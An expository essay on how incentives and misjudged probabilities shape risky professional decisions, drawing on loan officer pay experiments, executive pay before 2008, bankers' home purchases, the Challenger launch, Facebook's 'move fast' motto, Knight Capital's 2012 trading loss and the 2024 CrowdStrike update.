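In 2004 one of the largest American banks decided to encourage its small-business loan officers to look for new customers. As a trial, from January 2005 it paid about half of the officers in its New England division 80 percent of their old salary plus a bonus, and kept the others on a fixed salary. Half of the bonus score depended on how much money an officer lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly the officer decided. To protect quality, the bank withheld the bonus if reviewers found fault with more than 5 percent of an officer's approvals.

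*Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) found that loan officers paid a bonus for volume made 31 percent more loans than officers on salary, and their average loan was 15 percent larger. Their approved loans looked no riskier on paper, but the default rate was 24 percent higher. Within a year, 5.2 percent of their loans fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 4.2 percent for officers on salary.

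That difference of one percentage point is larger than it looks. For every 100 loans that officers would have made on a salary, about 4 of which would have defaulted, they now made 131, and nearly 7 defaulted. If the original 100 did no worse than before, the extra 31 defaulted at a rate of about 8 percent, or twice the usual rate. (The increase in loan size probably explains some of this.)

The bank wanted new customers, but Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant increase in the number or quality of applications, although the study's abstract mentions new ones. Officers approved more of the people who were applying anyway, and lent them more. About 17 percent of loans in the bonus group were larger than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5 percent in the other group.

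Officers on the bonus also used information differently. An officer at this bank interviewed each applicant and gave an internal risk rating, which could reflect soft information such as doubts about the applicant's plans. Officers on salary took these ratings into account when they approved loans. Officers on the bonus gave them almost no weight and relied about twice as heavily on outside credit scores. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that these officers were overlooking bad signs, though it is hard to say whether they ignored the signs or stopped looking for them. As with the subprime mortgages that Rajan and colleagues studied, a default model fitted to earlier loans then stopped working.

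Unlike the subprime lenders, this bank kept all its small-business loans, so securitization cannot explain the decline. General optimism about the economy cannot easily explain it either, because both groups worked in the same region in the same year. The bank chose officers for the bonus according to which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. This was not random assignment, but the two groups' applications and loans had been similar in 2004.

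More defaults did not necessarily mean less profit, since the additional loans also earned interest. But the bank's risk managers checked the results every month, and at the start of 2006 they reported more defaults than expected and recommended ending the bonus, so the bank put everyone back on a salary. The bank would have had much less reason to check the results if it had sold the loans.

### Three ways to pay Indian loan officers

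Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, assigned pay schemes at random, which the American bank had not done. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, and asked them to judge real applications for small unsecured business loans. A lender had already processed them, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad and could pay the officers according to the results. Each officer reviewed six files per session: four loans that had performed, one that had not, and one application the lender had rejected.

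The researchers compared three main schemes:

| Scheme | What the officer earned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one, 10 rupees for declining | Officers approved 71 percent of applications |
| Volume bonus | 20 rupees for every approval | Approvals rose by about 8 percentage points, and profit per loan fell by up to 5 percent of the median loan |
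| Penalty scheme | A larger reward for approving a good loan, but a loss of 100 rupees for a bad one | Officers were 11 points less likely to approve bad loans, and profit per loan rose by about 3 percent of the median loan |

The penalty made officers read more of each application. In some sessions they had to pay 3 rupees for each extra section, and they looked at about four sections on average. They looked at roughly one more under the penalty scheme than under the baseline. Total approvals fell by less than 4 percentage points, so the penalty did not simply frighten officers into refusing everyone.

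Under the volume bonus, an officer who cared only about money would have approved every application without reading it. The officers in the study still turned down about a fifth of the applications, and they did not read significantly less than under the baseline. Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers were concerned about their careers or reputations. That concern is probably stronger in a real job, where a run of bad loans can get someone fired.

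The officers also scored each applicant's credit risk. These scores did not affect their pay, and the researchers told them that the staff running the experiment would never review the scores. Even so, officers on the volume bonus rated the same applicants as safer. They may have missed some warning signs, or they may have been reluctant to approve a loan after giving it a bad score. Cole and colleagues also consider wishful thinking, in which officers come to believe that the loans they want to approve are good, but they could not separate these explanations. If it was wishful thinking, the bonus lowered the officers' estimate of *p*, the chance of a loss, and officers who sincerely believed the loans were safe did so partly because of how they were paid.

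### Leaving before the loss

A penalty for bad results has little effect on someone who will have moved on by the time they appear. Jackall's 1988 book *Moral Mazes*, based on interviews with managers at two industrial firms and a public relations agency, described people who succeeded by outrunning their mistakes. In a passage reproduced in *Moral Mazes by Robert Jackall*, a page of extracts from the book, a company lawyer says that if something went wrong after he had changed jobs, nobody would trace it to him, because the company had no system for tracking such things. The problem would belong to whoever held the job by then. He thought senior people had risen by never staying anywhere long enough for their problems to catch up with them.

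Suppose a factory manager can put off a $6 million repair, and the equipment is equally likely to fail in any one of the next ten years. If she expects a promotion in two years, there is an 80 percent chance that it will fail when someone else is in charge, while the saving appears under her name in this year's accounts. Jackall (2009) wrote in *Moral Mazes Redux*, a later essay on the same research, that managers who skimp on maintenance under pressure for short-run gains rarely have to answer for it when the equipment fails. By then, they may have risen far enough to decide whom to blame.

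He also observed that large organizations keep managers away from the people they affect. An executive rarely meets the workers who lose their jobs or the customers a product injures. This probably weakens the sympathy that might otherwise make her act as if she bore more of the loss.

Jackall provides good evidence of how managers at a few companies in the 1980s understood success, but not of how often people in general escape the consequences of their mistakes. Another 36 companies had refused him full access. In his essay, he also blames the same "organized irresponsibility" for the 2008 financial crisis, but on much thinner evidence, since he had not studied investment bankers in depth.

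Ambition can also make people careful. Agarwal and Ben-David found that, once the bonus began, longer-serving officers had approval rates 2.5 percentage points higher than their colleagues', and suggested that these officers worried less about their careers. A junior officer who needs a good record for her next promotion has a reason to avoid bad loans if that record follows her, though in the companies Jackall described it often didn't.

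### Executives' pay before 2008

The executives who decided how to pay loan officers also received bonuses. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) challenged the common assumption that these bonuses could not have encouraged recklessness, since the executives lost fortunes when their firms collapsed. It estimated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out a total of about $1.4 billion through cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. This was much more than their shares had been worth at the start of the period, so they came out well ahead despite their losses when the two investment banks failed in 2008.

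Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared a larger group of banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. They should have done better if badly designed pay had caused the trouble. Banks that relied more on cash bonuses or share options did not do worse. The chief executives also didn't sell their shares as the crisis approached, and lost a great deal of money.

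Fahlenbrach and Stulz have the better evidence about what executives believed, since people who knew their bank was about to fail would have sold their shares. But Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives could lose a fortune and still come out ahead overall. An executive with $100 million safely in cash has less reason to find out whether the rest of their money is at risk.

The finding about shareholders doesn't show that executive pay is harmless either. A bank's shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and further losses fall on its creditors and sometimes on taxpayers. A chief executive who serves shareholders faithfully will therefore take a risk that benefits them even if it is bad for everyone else.

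Studies of executives may also conflict because they leave out the pay of ordinary employees, an explanation Cole and colleagues cite from Acharya, Litov and Sepe. The American bonus trial makes this plausible, since lending got worse after the loan officers' pay changed.

### Holding back bonuses and taking them back

In a 2009 speech that Cole and colleagues quote in a later draft of their study, Daniel Tarullo, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, complained that banks had based bonuses on immediate revenue, although the risks might take months or years to appear. The same year, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, recommended that banks hold back a large part of senior staff's bonuses, such as 40 to 60 percent, for at least three years. If the work turns out badly in the meantime, the bank can cancel the unpaid part. Deferral therefore also affects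 people who have changed jobs, unless a new employer makes up for the lost bonus.

In the Indian experiment, deferring pay eliminated the improvement in screening that the penalty scheme had produced. Under the penalty scheme with immediate payment, officers bought about 1.2 more sections of each application than under the baseline. When the researchers paid the same amounts 90 days later, officers bought about half a section fewer than under the baseline. People may discount later pay because they are impatient, need the money now or expect to leave. Cole and colleagues (2015) name deferral as one of two common features of loan officers' contracts that mute the benefits of performance pay.

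However, a delay also weakens harmful bonuses. Officers whose volume bonus was delayed by three months approved about as many loans as those who got it immediately, but their loans seem to have been more profitable. A real bank defers a bonus to find out whether the loans were good. In this experiment, the researchers already knew how every loan had turned out, so they measured how much deferral reduces motivation but not its main benefit.

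Clawback goes further than deferral by taking back pay already awarded if the work later proves harmful. Cole and colleagues tested something similar by giving officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose if they approved bad loans. Without this money at stake, an officer's bonus could not fall below zero, however badly she chose. The officers seemed to screen slightly more, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The test was mild, since 200 rupees was less than two hours' pay for a typical officer and nobody could lose a job.

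Clawback rules differ in what triggers them. The Dodd-Frank Act required American regulators to make listed companies recover executives' bonuses that had depended on incorrect accounts, but the regulators did not finish the rule until 2022. The rule does not apply when a bank records a bad loan correctly and then loses money on it. British rules are broader. Since 2015, they have required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, including for misconduct or serious failures of risk management.

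Boards have seldom taken back money they already paid. The best-known exception is Wells Fargo, an American bank whose branch staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorized. In 2017 its board said it would take another $75 million from two former executives. About $28 million of this was pay that the former chief executive, John Stumpf, had already received. The rest was share options that the former head of the branch business had not yet used. Cancelling an option is much easier than getting someone to return money, which is a good reason to defer bonuses.

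Both remedies also depend on how soon the harm appears. More than 90 percent of defaults on the Indian loans happened within five months, so even a short deferral would cover most of them. But if a practice has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, there is a 97 percent chance that none will happen during a three-year deferral and a 93 percent chance that none will happen during a seven-year clawback period. If none happens, the employee keeps the whole bonus, however dangerous the practice was.

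## Whether professionals know the risk they take

Deferred bonuses and clawbacks deter only people who think a loss is reasonably likely, so it matters whether the bankers who packaged subprime mortgages expected one. Their explanations after the crash are poor evidence of what they believed, because few people would admit to having expected a loss. How they used their own money before the crash is better evidence.

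### What bankers did with their own houses

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied how people in the mortgage securitization business bought and sold their own homes. A banker bears little of the loss on a bad security she sells, but nearly all of the loss when her own house falls in value. If she expected a crash, she had good reason to sell her house, or at least not to buy another, however her employer paid her.

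The researchers sampled 613 names from the 1,760 people who had registered for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas at the start of 2006. They dropped people who worked on things like credit card debt or whom they could not identify in public records, which left 400. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, senior enough to price and trade mortgage securities but below the top executives. The researchers deliberately included extra people from the firms most closely associated with the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. They then used property records to find out which properties each person had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

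Cheng and colleagues compared these managers with two other groups of 400. The first group was stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The second group was lawyers who did not practise real estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work, who represented the wealthy public.

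The managers neither sold more homes than the other groups in 2004–2006 nor bought fewer, as they should have if they had seen the crash coming. The clearest evidence comes from purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes, since people often buy a first home for family reasons. In 2005 the managers made about 12 such purchases for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the boom and crash were much more severe than in New York, though that comparison covered only 52 people.

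These purchases cost the managers money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's return with what they would have earned by keeping the houses they owned in 2000 and never trading. All three groups did worse than that. On this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts and 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, though the difference from the lawyers could be chance. A preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), found no significant difference between the managers' performance and that of either group. The evidence that the managers were more reckless than outsiders is therefore weaker than the evidence that they were no more cautious.

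Managers at firms that issued the securities did 6 points worse than those at firms that invested in them. The people creating the securities should have been the most likely to know that the market was about to collapse, so this result counts against the view that they knowingly passed on the risk.

The prices the managers paid for houses suggest that they did not expect a crash, although higher incomes may help explain why they bought. The average income of those who bought homes rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. Anyone who expected the housing market to collapse should also have expected the bonuses to stop, and so have bought a cheaper house relative to their income. The typical manager still paid about three times a year's income. There is also little reason to think the managers planned to default and leave the bank with the loss. They borrowed about 80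 percent of the price, as the other groups did, and showed little sign of favouring states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

### Bad loans and rising prices

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, although such bets were difficult and expensive. They also acknowledged that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble. The 2012 draft gives some reason to doubt that, because real estate lawyers did significantly better with their own homes than the managers did. The published article does not include that comparison.

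The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases do not show what they thought of subprime loans. A banker could know that the loans were bad and still not expect a crash. Lawsuits later uncovered e-mails in which people who worked on mortgage securities called the securities garbage.

Suppose a lender lends $200,000 on a $220,000 house to someone who probably cannot afford the loan. If prices rise by 10 percent, the house is worth $242,000, and the lender will probably get its money back even if the borrower defaults. If prices fall by 30 percent, the house is worth $154,000, and a default leaves the lender at least $46,000 short. A banker who is sure that prices will rise can therefore expect the borrower to default and still consider the loan safe.

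Moral hazard may explain why lenders stopped checking borrowers, while a mistaken belief about house prices explains why so few people in the business expected a disaster. Cheng, Raina and Xiong reached a similar view in a summary for the policy site VoxEU. They said their evidence did not contradict the research on bad incentives, but suggested that if people on Wall Street helped to loosen lending standards, they did so without expecting a wider crash.

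### The night before the Challenger launch

In the Challenger case, the people at risk were the seven crew members, and engineers had written down their doubts years in advance.

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint against the hot gas inside with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together as the designers had expected. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident reported in 1986 that Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious problems. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters, disagreed. In a memo of January 1978, they called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In a second memo a year later, they called Thiokol's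 position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to either memo.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the main O-rings. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring was not reliable and reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, but flights continued. In 1985 inspectors found damage to a backup ring in another joint, which meant that the main ring there had failed. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped further flights until the problem was resolved or the constraint formally waived. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

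On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the Challenger launch the next morning was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that the O-rings would not seal properly in such cold. One of them, Robert Ebeling, later recalled that the forecast was far below any temperature they had data for. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the problem by telephone, and Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

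The NASA managers on the call found mistakes in Thiokol's hastily prepared charts and criticized the analysis unusually harshly. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately. Their managers overruled the engineers and recommended launching when the call resumed. According to the Online Ethics Center, the engineers had persuaded one Thiokol decision-maker to oppose the launch, but he changed his vote under pressure from NASA and his own company's management. Challenger took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

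### How the damage came to seem normal

The Challenger launch looked like a knowing gamble to many people. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan thought so too when she began her research, but changed her mind after reading records of how NASA made its decisions. The publisher's summary of her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes the launch as a disastrous mistake.

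In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argued against the popular picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the likely penalty, much like a professional who takes a shortcut whenever *b* is greater than *s* × *p* × *L*. She thought the people at NASA and Thiokol had instead gone through the "normalization of deviance", in which a group comes to accept a departure from its own safety standard as normal.

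When a booster came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then looked for a cause, usually found one that seemed peculiar to that flight, fixed it and calculated that the joint could tolerate that much damage. They recorded the risk as acceptable and judged the next damage they found against this new standard. A group that accepts 10 percent more damage at each step will accept more than twice as much after eight steps, even if nobody would have agreed at the start to double it. Most flights also had no booster damage, which made it hard to see a pattern.

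Vaughan gives several reasons why nobody corrected the mistake. NASA had promised Congress routine and economical space flight, so the engineers were reluctant to stop for lengthy tests. They followed every procedure, which reassured them that their conclusions were sound. NASA's senior reviewers were supposed to challenge those conclusions, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers knew little about the boosters beyond what the booster team told them.

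These habits also affected the call on the night before the launch. NASA expected numbers, but the engineers' case against launching rested partly on judgement. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear relationship. The engineers had the same figures but had never made this comparison.

According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the rings but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing because he did not think it was his place. If she is right, even most of the people who opposed the launch had underestimated *p*.

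Vaughan also thinks that deliberate calculation is rarer elsewhere than people suppose. She cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found evidence in only two that people had carefully weighed the pros and cons. This gives her view some support, but people who weigh the gains against the harm to others have good reason not to write it down.

### What the managers knew

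The commission was much harder on the managers. It concluded that they "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were dangerous, in the words of *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. The commission also accused NASA of playing down the joint problems in briefings and reports.

Much of what Marshall's managers knew never reached the people above them. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, told the commission that he had decided not to pass Thiokol's concerns about the cold to the next level of management. The officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought these officials would very probably have cancelled the launch if they had known all the facts.

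Vaughan replies that NASA's rules permitted the actions the commission took for violations. This answers a charge of misconduct well, but it does not settle what the managers believed. NASA's procedures allowed Mulloy to waive the launch constraint, but he could hardly have done so six times without knowing there was a hazard. The waivers do not show how large he thought the hazard was.

Gradual acceptance also seems a poor explanation of why Thiokol's managers changed their minds. They had heard their own engineers' warning that evening, and NASA was an important customer, with a booster contract worth an estimated $800 million. Vaughan agrees that schedule pressure was critical, but thinks it influenced what people considered reasonable before they consciously weighed anything. That is plausible but hard to test, because a manager who had convinced himself the launch was safe might leave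 the same paperwork as one who knowingly took the risk.

Even selfish managers would probably have postponed the Challenger launch if they had thought a disaster at all likely. They did not risk their lives, but they had a lot to lose, and launching mainly spared them a delay. Unlike a subprime loan, which might go bad years after the lender sold it, when few people would remember who had approved it, a booster would fail within minutes on national television, and investigators would soon trace the decision to them. The commission wrote that neither Thiokol's management nor the project managers at Marshall appeared to believe that the O-ring risk was critical.

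Vaughan is therefore probably right that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. But the commission argues more convincingly that they should have known the risk, since they had received written warnings for years and a direct warning the night before the launch.

### How incentives shape belief

Incentives may cause even a sincere belief that a risk is small. The Indian loan officers who were paid a volume bonus may have convinced themselves that their applicants were safe. The economist Roland Bénabou has shown how such wishful thinking could spread through a whole organization.

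In Bénabou's model of groupthink, people feel pleasure or dread when they think about the future, so they are tempted to ignore bad news. Someone who accepts the news can prepare for trouble but has to live with the worry. How tempted each person is to ignore the news depends on what everyone else does.

Suppose an employee sees signs that her firm is in trouble. If she faces the facts, she can save $20,000, perhaps by looking for another job early. If her colleagues also face them, they will fix most of the problem and she will lose only $50,000. If they don't, she will lose $500,000. Suppose also that dreading a loss is as bad for her as losing a tenth of the amount. When her colleagues are realistic, the dread is as bad as losing $5,000, which is less than the $20,000 she saves, so she faces the facts. When they are in denial, the dread is as bad as losing $50,000, which is more than she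 saves, so she goes into denial too.

Denial spreads in this example because each person's denial makes the future worse for everybody else. The example also suggests that giving people a bigger stake can backfire. If an employee has all her savings in her firm's shares but can do little to keep the firm from failing, her stake mainly gives her more reason not to think about the risk.

A firm can also end up with overconfident staff through hiring alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some firms may prefer to hire optimists because optimists need less pay to take risks. An employee who sincerely believes that a risky product is safe is also more convincing to customers. Employees at such a firm may all be honest about the danger, but most will underestimate it.

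### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. If the 34 people on the call before the Challenger launch had split the blame equally, each would have borne about 3 percent of it.

When people divide the work, each of them also has only part of the information. According to Vaughan, people at NASA heard Thiokol recommend the launch but did not know that its engineers still objected, because Thiokol had muted its line during the private discussion. The engineers did not know that people at the other two sites had been expecting a cancellation. Some participants who had useful information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently or deferred to more senior people. Everyone could reasonably assume that someone better informed had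 made the decision.

Involving many people can therefore reduce both *s* and each person's estimate of *p*. Suppose three people each know of one mild warning sign, and the danger is obvious only to someone who knows all three. Each may honestly think the risk is small. Making each person liable for the whole loss will help only if it leads them to share what they know.

Thompson argued that we can still judge individuals by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse for not knowing better. On that view, an engineer who raised an objection and lost the argument is much less to blame than a manager who decided not to pass the objection on.

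### Telling a small share from a misjudged probability

Some observations help to tell whether someone took a risk because she bore a small share of the loss or because she misjudged the probability:

| Observation | If her share is small | If she misjudged the probability |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the same risk with her own money | She avoids it | She takes it |
| Her share of the loss rises, but the danger does not change | She takes more care | She takes little more care |
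| She sees better evidence, but her share does not change | She carries on | She stops |
| Investigators read her private messages | She admits the danger | She says that the practice is safe |

Researchers can rarely make all these observations in one case. The study of bankers' homes is a good example of the first. A similar study of AI company staff who fear a worldwide disaster would be harder, because they cannot avoid that risk by being more careful in their private lives.

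The American bank's bonus trial comes close to the second observation, although the bank changed what its loan officers gained from each loan, *b*, rather than their share of the loss. Their lending got worse, which suggests that incentives mattered, not just a misjudged *p*.

For Challenger, the third observation is hypothetical. The commission thought senior officials would probably have cancelled the launch if they had known the facts, which implies that their main problem was ignorance. We cannot say the same of Mulloy and Reinartz, who knew much more and went ahead.

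Private messages are useful evidence of what a decision-maker knew only if the decision-maker wrote them. The Marshall memos show that some engineers recognized the danger, but not that Thiokol's managers did. An e-mail that calls a security garbage is stronger evidence if its writer was also selling the security, but the writer may still have expected rising house prices to cover the losses.

These tests can also show that a belief was sincere without showing where it came from. Cheng and colleagues make this point about their own study. The securitization managers bought houses, which fits both an honest mistake and a mistake that their pay encouraged. If they had avoided buying, that would have been evidence against the idea that bad incentives had distorted their beliefs. One way to separate the two explanations is to raise people's share of the loss and see whether they start looking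 for information. When the Indian loan officers faced a penalty for bad loans, they paid to read more of each application.

### Why the remedies differ

Suppose the professional whose shortcut is worth $10,000 to her bears 2 percent of the possible $5 million loss, and thinks the chance of that loss is 0.1 percent when it is actually 1 percent. She expects the shortcut to cost her $100 on average. If her share rises to 50 percent, she expects to lose $2,500 and still takes the shortcut. If she instead learns the true odds but her share stays at 2 percent, she expects to lose $1,000 and still takes it. If she knows the true odds and also bears half of the loss, she expects to lose $25,000 and doesn't take it.

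A regulator who tries only one of these remedies and sees no improvement may wrongly conclude that it targeted the wrong cause. Risk retention, clawbacks and liability all raise *s*. Correcting *p* takes better evidence and people willing to look at it, and may also require someone with the authority to stop the work, such as an outside reviewer or an engineer with a protected right to refuse.

Vaughan doubts that punishment does much to prevent harm when people think they are behaving normally. If an organization fires a manager but keeps the same schedule and budget, the next manager will face the same pressures. She also warns that fines can make matters worse by putting a firm under more pressure to cut costs. She would rather have inspectors visit often, since they may notice what the staff have stopped seeing. She would also rather make top managers set goals that their staff have the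 resources to meet.

Better evidence about one danger may not help with the next. In 2003 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan took part in the investigation, whose findings were similar to those on Challenger. At a NASA lunch in Washington afterwards, one woman burst into tears and told her, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine.

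## "Move fast" culture in software

A company that runs a website can often undo a mistake within minutes, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle once its boosters had lit. Many software engineers therefore prefer to release work early and fix what goes wrong, rather than try to find every fault first. The best-known motto for this attitude is Facebook's "move fast and break things".

Moving fast can be a sensible way to develop software, but it can also leave other people to discover the faults when those faults harm them.

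### Facebook's motto

Facebook's motto was originally for staff. Fortune (2012) described posters all over the company's campus that read "Move fast. Break things" and "Done is better than perfect". In early 2012, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the idea to investors in *Letter From Mark Zuckerberg, Continued*. He wrote that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. The argument suited investors because they would share the profits from speed. Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* also quotes him as saying that it was more useful to make things happen and apologize later than to get every detail right first.

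On 30 April 2014, Zuckerberg told a conference of outside developers that Facebook had changed the motto to "Move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. He said that breaking things no longer made Facebook faster, because its engineers had to slow down to fix the bugs (quoted in Hoffmann, 2014, *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*). According to The Next Web (2014), he also promised to fix major bugs within 48 hours and to keep the company's core APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' apps connect to Facebook, stable for two years. Developers had often complained that Facebook's updates broke their apps, and BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over* interpreted the change as an attempt to attract them.

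So Facebook became more careful about errors that slowed its own engineers or annoyed developers it wanted to keep. Users whose personal data leaked had much less influence, since many would never find out about the leak. A company that avoids breaking things because breakage slows its work will protect outsiders only when harm to them also slows its work.

### When breaking things is cheap

Engineers who release software quickly usually release it in small pieces, which makes failures easier to trace. When a release with only one change goes wrong, they know where to look, but with 100 changes the cause could be any one of them or any of the 4,950 possible pairs. They also send each change to a small group of users first, watch for errors, and restore the old version as soon as they see any.

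Suppose a website has 10 million users, and a change introduces a bug that costs each affected user 10 cents an hour in wasted time. If the company releases the change to everyone and notices the bug a day later, users lose $24 million. If it starts with 1 percent of users and reverses the change after 15 minutes, they lose $2,500.

Now suppose that one release in ten has such a bug, and that thorough testing would catch it but costs $10,000 per release. With the staged rollout, skipping the test saves $10,000 and costs users an average of $250, so testing would be wasteful even for a company that cared about its users as much as itself. Without the staged rollout, skipping the test costs users an average of $2.4 million.

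The best-known evidence that speed and safety can go together comes from DORA, a research programme that Google bought in 2018. It runs a yearly survey of software workers on how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause a failure and how long the team takes to recover. In its 2024 report, the best-performing group released changes several times a day, about 5 percent of them failed, and the teams recovered within an hour. The worst group released changes between once a month and once every six months, about 40 percent of them failed, and recovery took between a week and a month.

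DORA's data are people's own answers about their teams, which it does not check against the teams' records, and the teams are not a random sample. Skill and good tools may make a team both fast and reliable, in which case a weaker team that simply started releasing more often would get worse. Faster groups were also not always more reliable in the 2024 report. The second-fastest group had failures in 20 percent of its changes, twice the rate of the next slower group.

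A team with a low failure rate can also have many failures if it releases often. A team that makes 1,000 releases a year and fails on 5 percent of them has 50 failures, while a team that makes four releases and fails on 40 percent has fewer than two. The fast team still has less downtime, at most 50 hours a year compared with at least 270 for the slow team. But if any failure, however brief, could kill someone, the fast team's 50 failures would be much worse.

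The case for speed therefore depends on whether the people who release the software can see errors quickly, can undo them, and suffer the harm themselves. Who suffers the harm also affects how quickly errors are seen, because companies tend to monitor whatever costs them money. An online shop will notice within minutes that customers can't pay, but it may take months to notice that strangers can read customers' addresses. Engineers can then fix the leak, but they can't retrieve addresses that strangers have already copied.

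### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight bore most of this loss, so moral hazard is an unlikely explanation, at least for the firm as a whole.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an update to the program that Knight used to send orders to stock exchanges. The update was for a new trading scheme that would open at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. From 27 July, Knight's staff copied the new code onto the program's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one, and nobody checked that all eight had the new code.

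That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop, and did not retest the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with this setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth sent out orders without stopping. Knight made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

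Knight sensibly copied the code in stages, but the new scheme had not yet started, so the early stages apparently never handled the kind of order that would have exposed the mistake. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened, all naming an error with Power Peg, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's engineers then tried to undo the release by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Even a successful reversal would only have prevented further trades, since Knight had already bought billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want and sold billions more it didn't have.

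Knight's managers probably believed their controls were adequate. The chief executive had signed a certificate that year about the firm's compliance with the SEC's rule on such controls. The SEC accepted that he and the eight senior employees who reported to him on it believed that Knight complied. But they had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could go wrong in a similar way, much as the shuttle engineers had fixed each damaged joint.

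No technician could have paid for a $460 million loss, so individual employees may still have had little at stake. But the SEC's account contains no sign that anyone gained much by skipping a check that would have taken a few minutes. The firm seems more likely to have badly underestimated *p*, the chance of a disaster.

Some of the effects reached outsiders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent during the 45 minutes, and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC 2013), but its own mistake had already cost it 38 times as much. Its parent company merged with a rival within a year.

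### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the machine. Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike often sends small updates with rules for recognizing new attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these updates went wrong. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied information for only 20 of them. This made no difference at first, because every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so Falcon never looked for one. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. Falcon looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read memory it should not have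 touched, and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, but its 12 automated tests all used the wildcard too. A separate program for checking updates approved the faulty rule because its developers had also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. Several earlier updates had worked, which probably reassured the company, but none of them had used the part that was broken.

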